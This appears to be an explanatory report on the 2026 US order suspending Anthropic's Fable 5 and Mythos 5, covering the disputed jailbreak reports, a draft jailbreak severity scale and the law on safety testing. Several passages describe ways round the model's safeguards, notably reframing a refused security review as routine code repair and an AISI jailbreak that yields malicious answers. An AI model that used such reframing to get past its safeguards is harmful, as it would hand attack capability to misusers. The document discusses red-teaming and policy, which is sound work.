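Few outsiders had seen the report behind the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, so the public argument relied on competing descriptions of it. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order on June 12. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. On June 30, Anthropic linked the order to the Amazon report.

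Officials gave a broader explanation. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one said the controls resulted from how Anthropic had responded to the problem. According to the article, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that it had never refused to fix anything.

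Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that issued the order, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. The Amazon report evidently started the process that led to the order, but officials have not said it was the only reason.

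SiliconANGLE (2026) reported another bypass, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said his team had developed within hours. It drew out malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days it sometimes worked on tasks with several steps. That sounds more serious than what Anthropic says Amazon found. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that every jailbreak disclosed to it was benign or minor, unless the company counted this one as minor.

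Katie Moussouris, a security executive who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 code containing known or planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when they presented the work as ordinary repair. They then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Willison (2026) quotes her telling The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" for defense. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and check the fix, and she thinks removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at repairing code.

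Moussouris said Anthropic wasn't paying her, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she isn't simply the company's ally. Still, her argument doesn't quite show there was no bypass. Fable 5 refused a task under one description and did much of it under another, and Anthropic says its safeguards were meant to block that behavior. This was a jailbreak by the usual definition, but it may have been nearly harmless, since Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit for the one vulnerability.

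The government's own testers may also have thought the safeguards were strong, even though the safeguards' failure was the supposed reason for the order. Kessler told the committee that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, researchers there tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked the department on June 18 whether the dangerous ability was unique to these models and whether the department had tested other models the same way.

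On June 26 Commerce let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again, but its letter did not exempt Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the models.

The two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a hacking jailbreak on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the method works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The total determines a level from 0 to 4. If the gain in ability is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0.

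On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the level would be 0 or close to it. If the workaround really gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, the level would be much higher. Reviewers can't use the scale to determine which is true, but it shows them that the rating depends on this fact. Because the baseline includes other companies' models, the same jailbreak scores lower once a competitor releases something equally capable, although the attacker can do just as much damage. And because the scores are added, a trivial gain that is broad, easy and public could outrank a large gain that is narrow and hard to find. Reviewers can correct for this only by raising a level, not by lowering one.

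Moussouris thinks the fix proved her point. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that the new classifier sent routine debugging to a weaker model and that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos, while attackers could use foreign and open-weight models that US export controls don't cover.

The order's legal basis was doubtful as well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, yet restricted foreigners everywhere. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. Commerce could answer that access makes distillation possible. The essay considers this argument weak because the same rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner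 in the United States as an export, even though an expert could work out some of the source code from it.

### What the law requires

No general federal law in the United States requires companies to test their chatbots' safeguards or report failures. The executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to restrict their models if they don't take part, so the arrangement is not entirely voluntary.

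California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how much they use outside evaluators. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident mostly covers harm that has already happened, so a tester's private demonstration of a jailbreak normally wouldn't count.

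The European Union's AI Act is more direct about testing. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the serious risks they find, and report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident here again means actual harm, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, does more for testers. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access, not to retaliate against those who follow the code's rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These terms are close to what Longpre and colleagues proposed, but a researcher using an ordinary account without the company's approval can't count on them.
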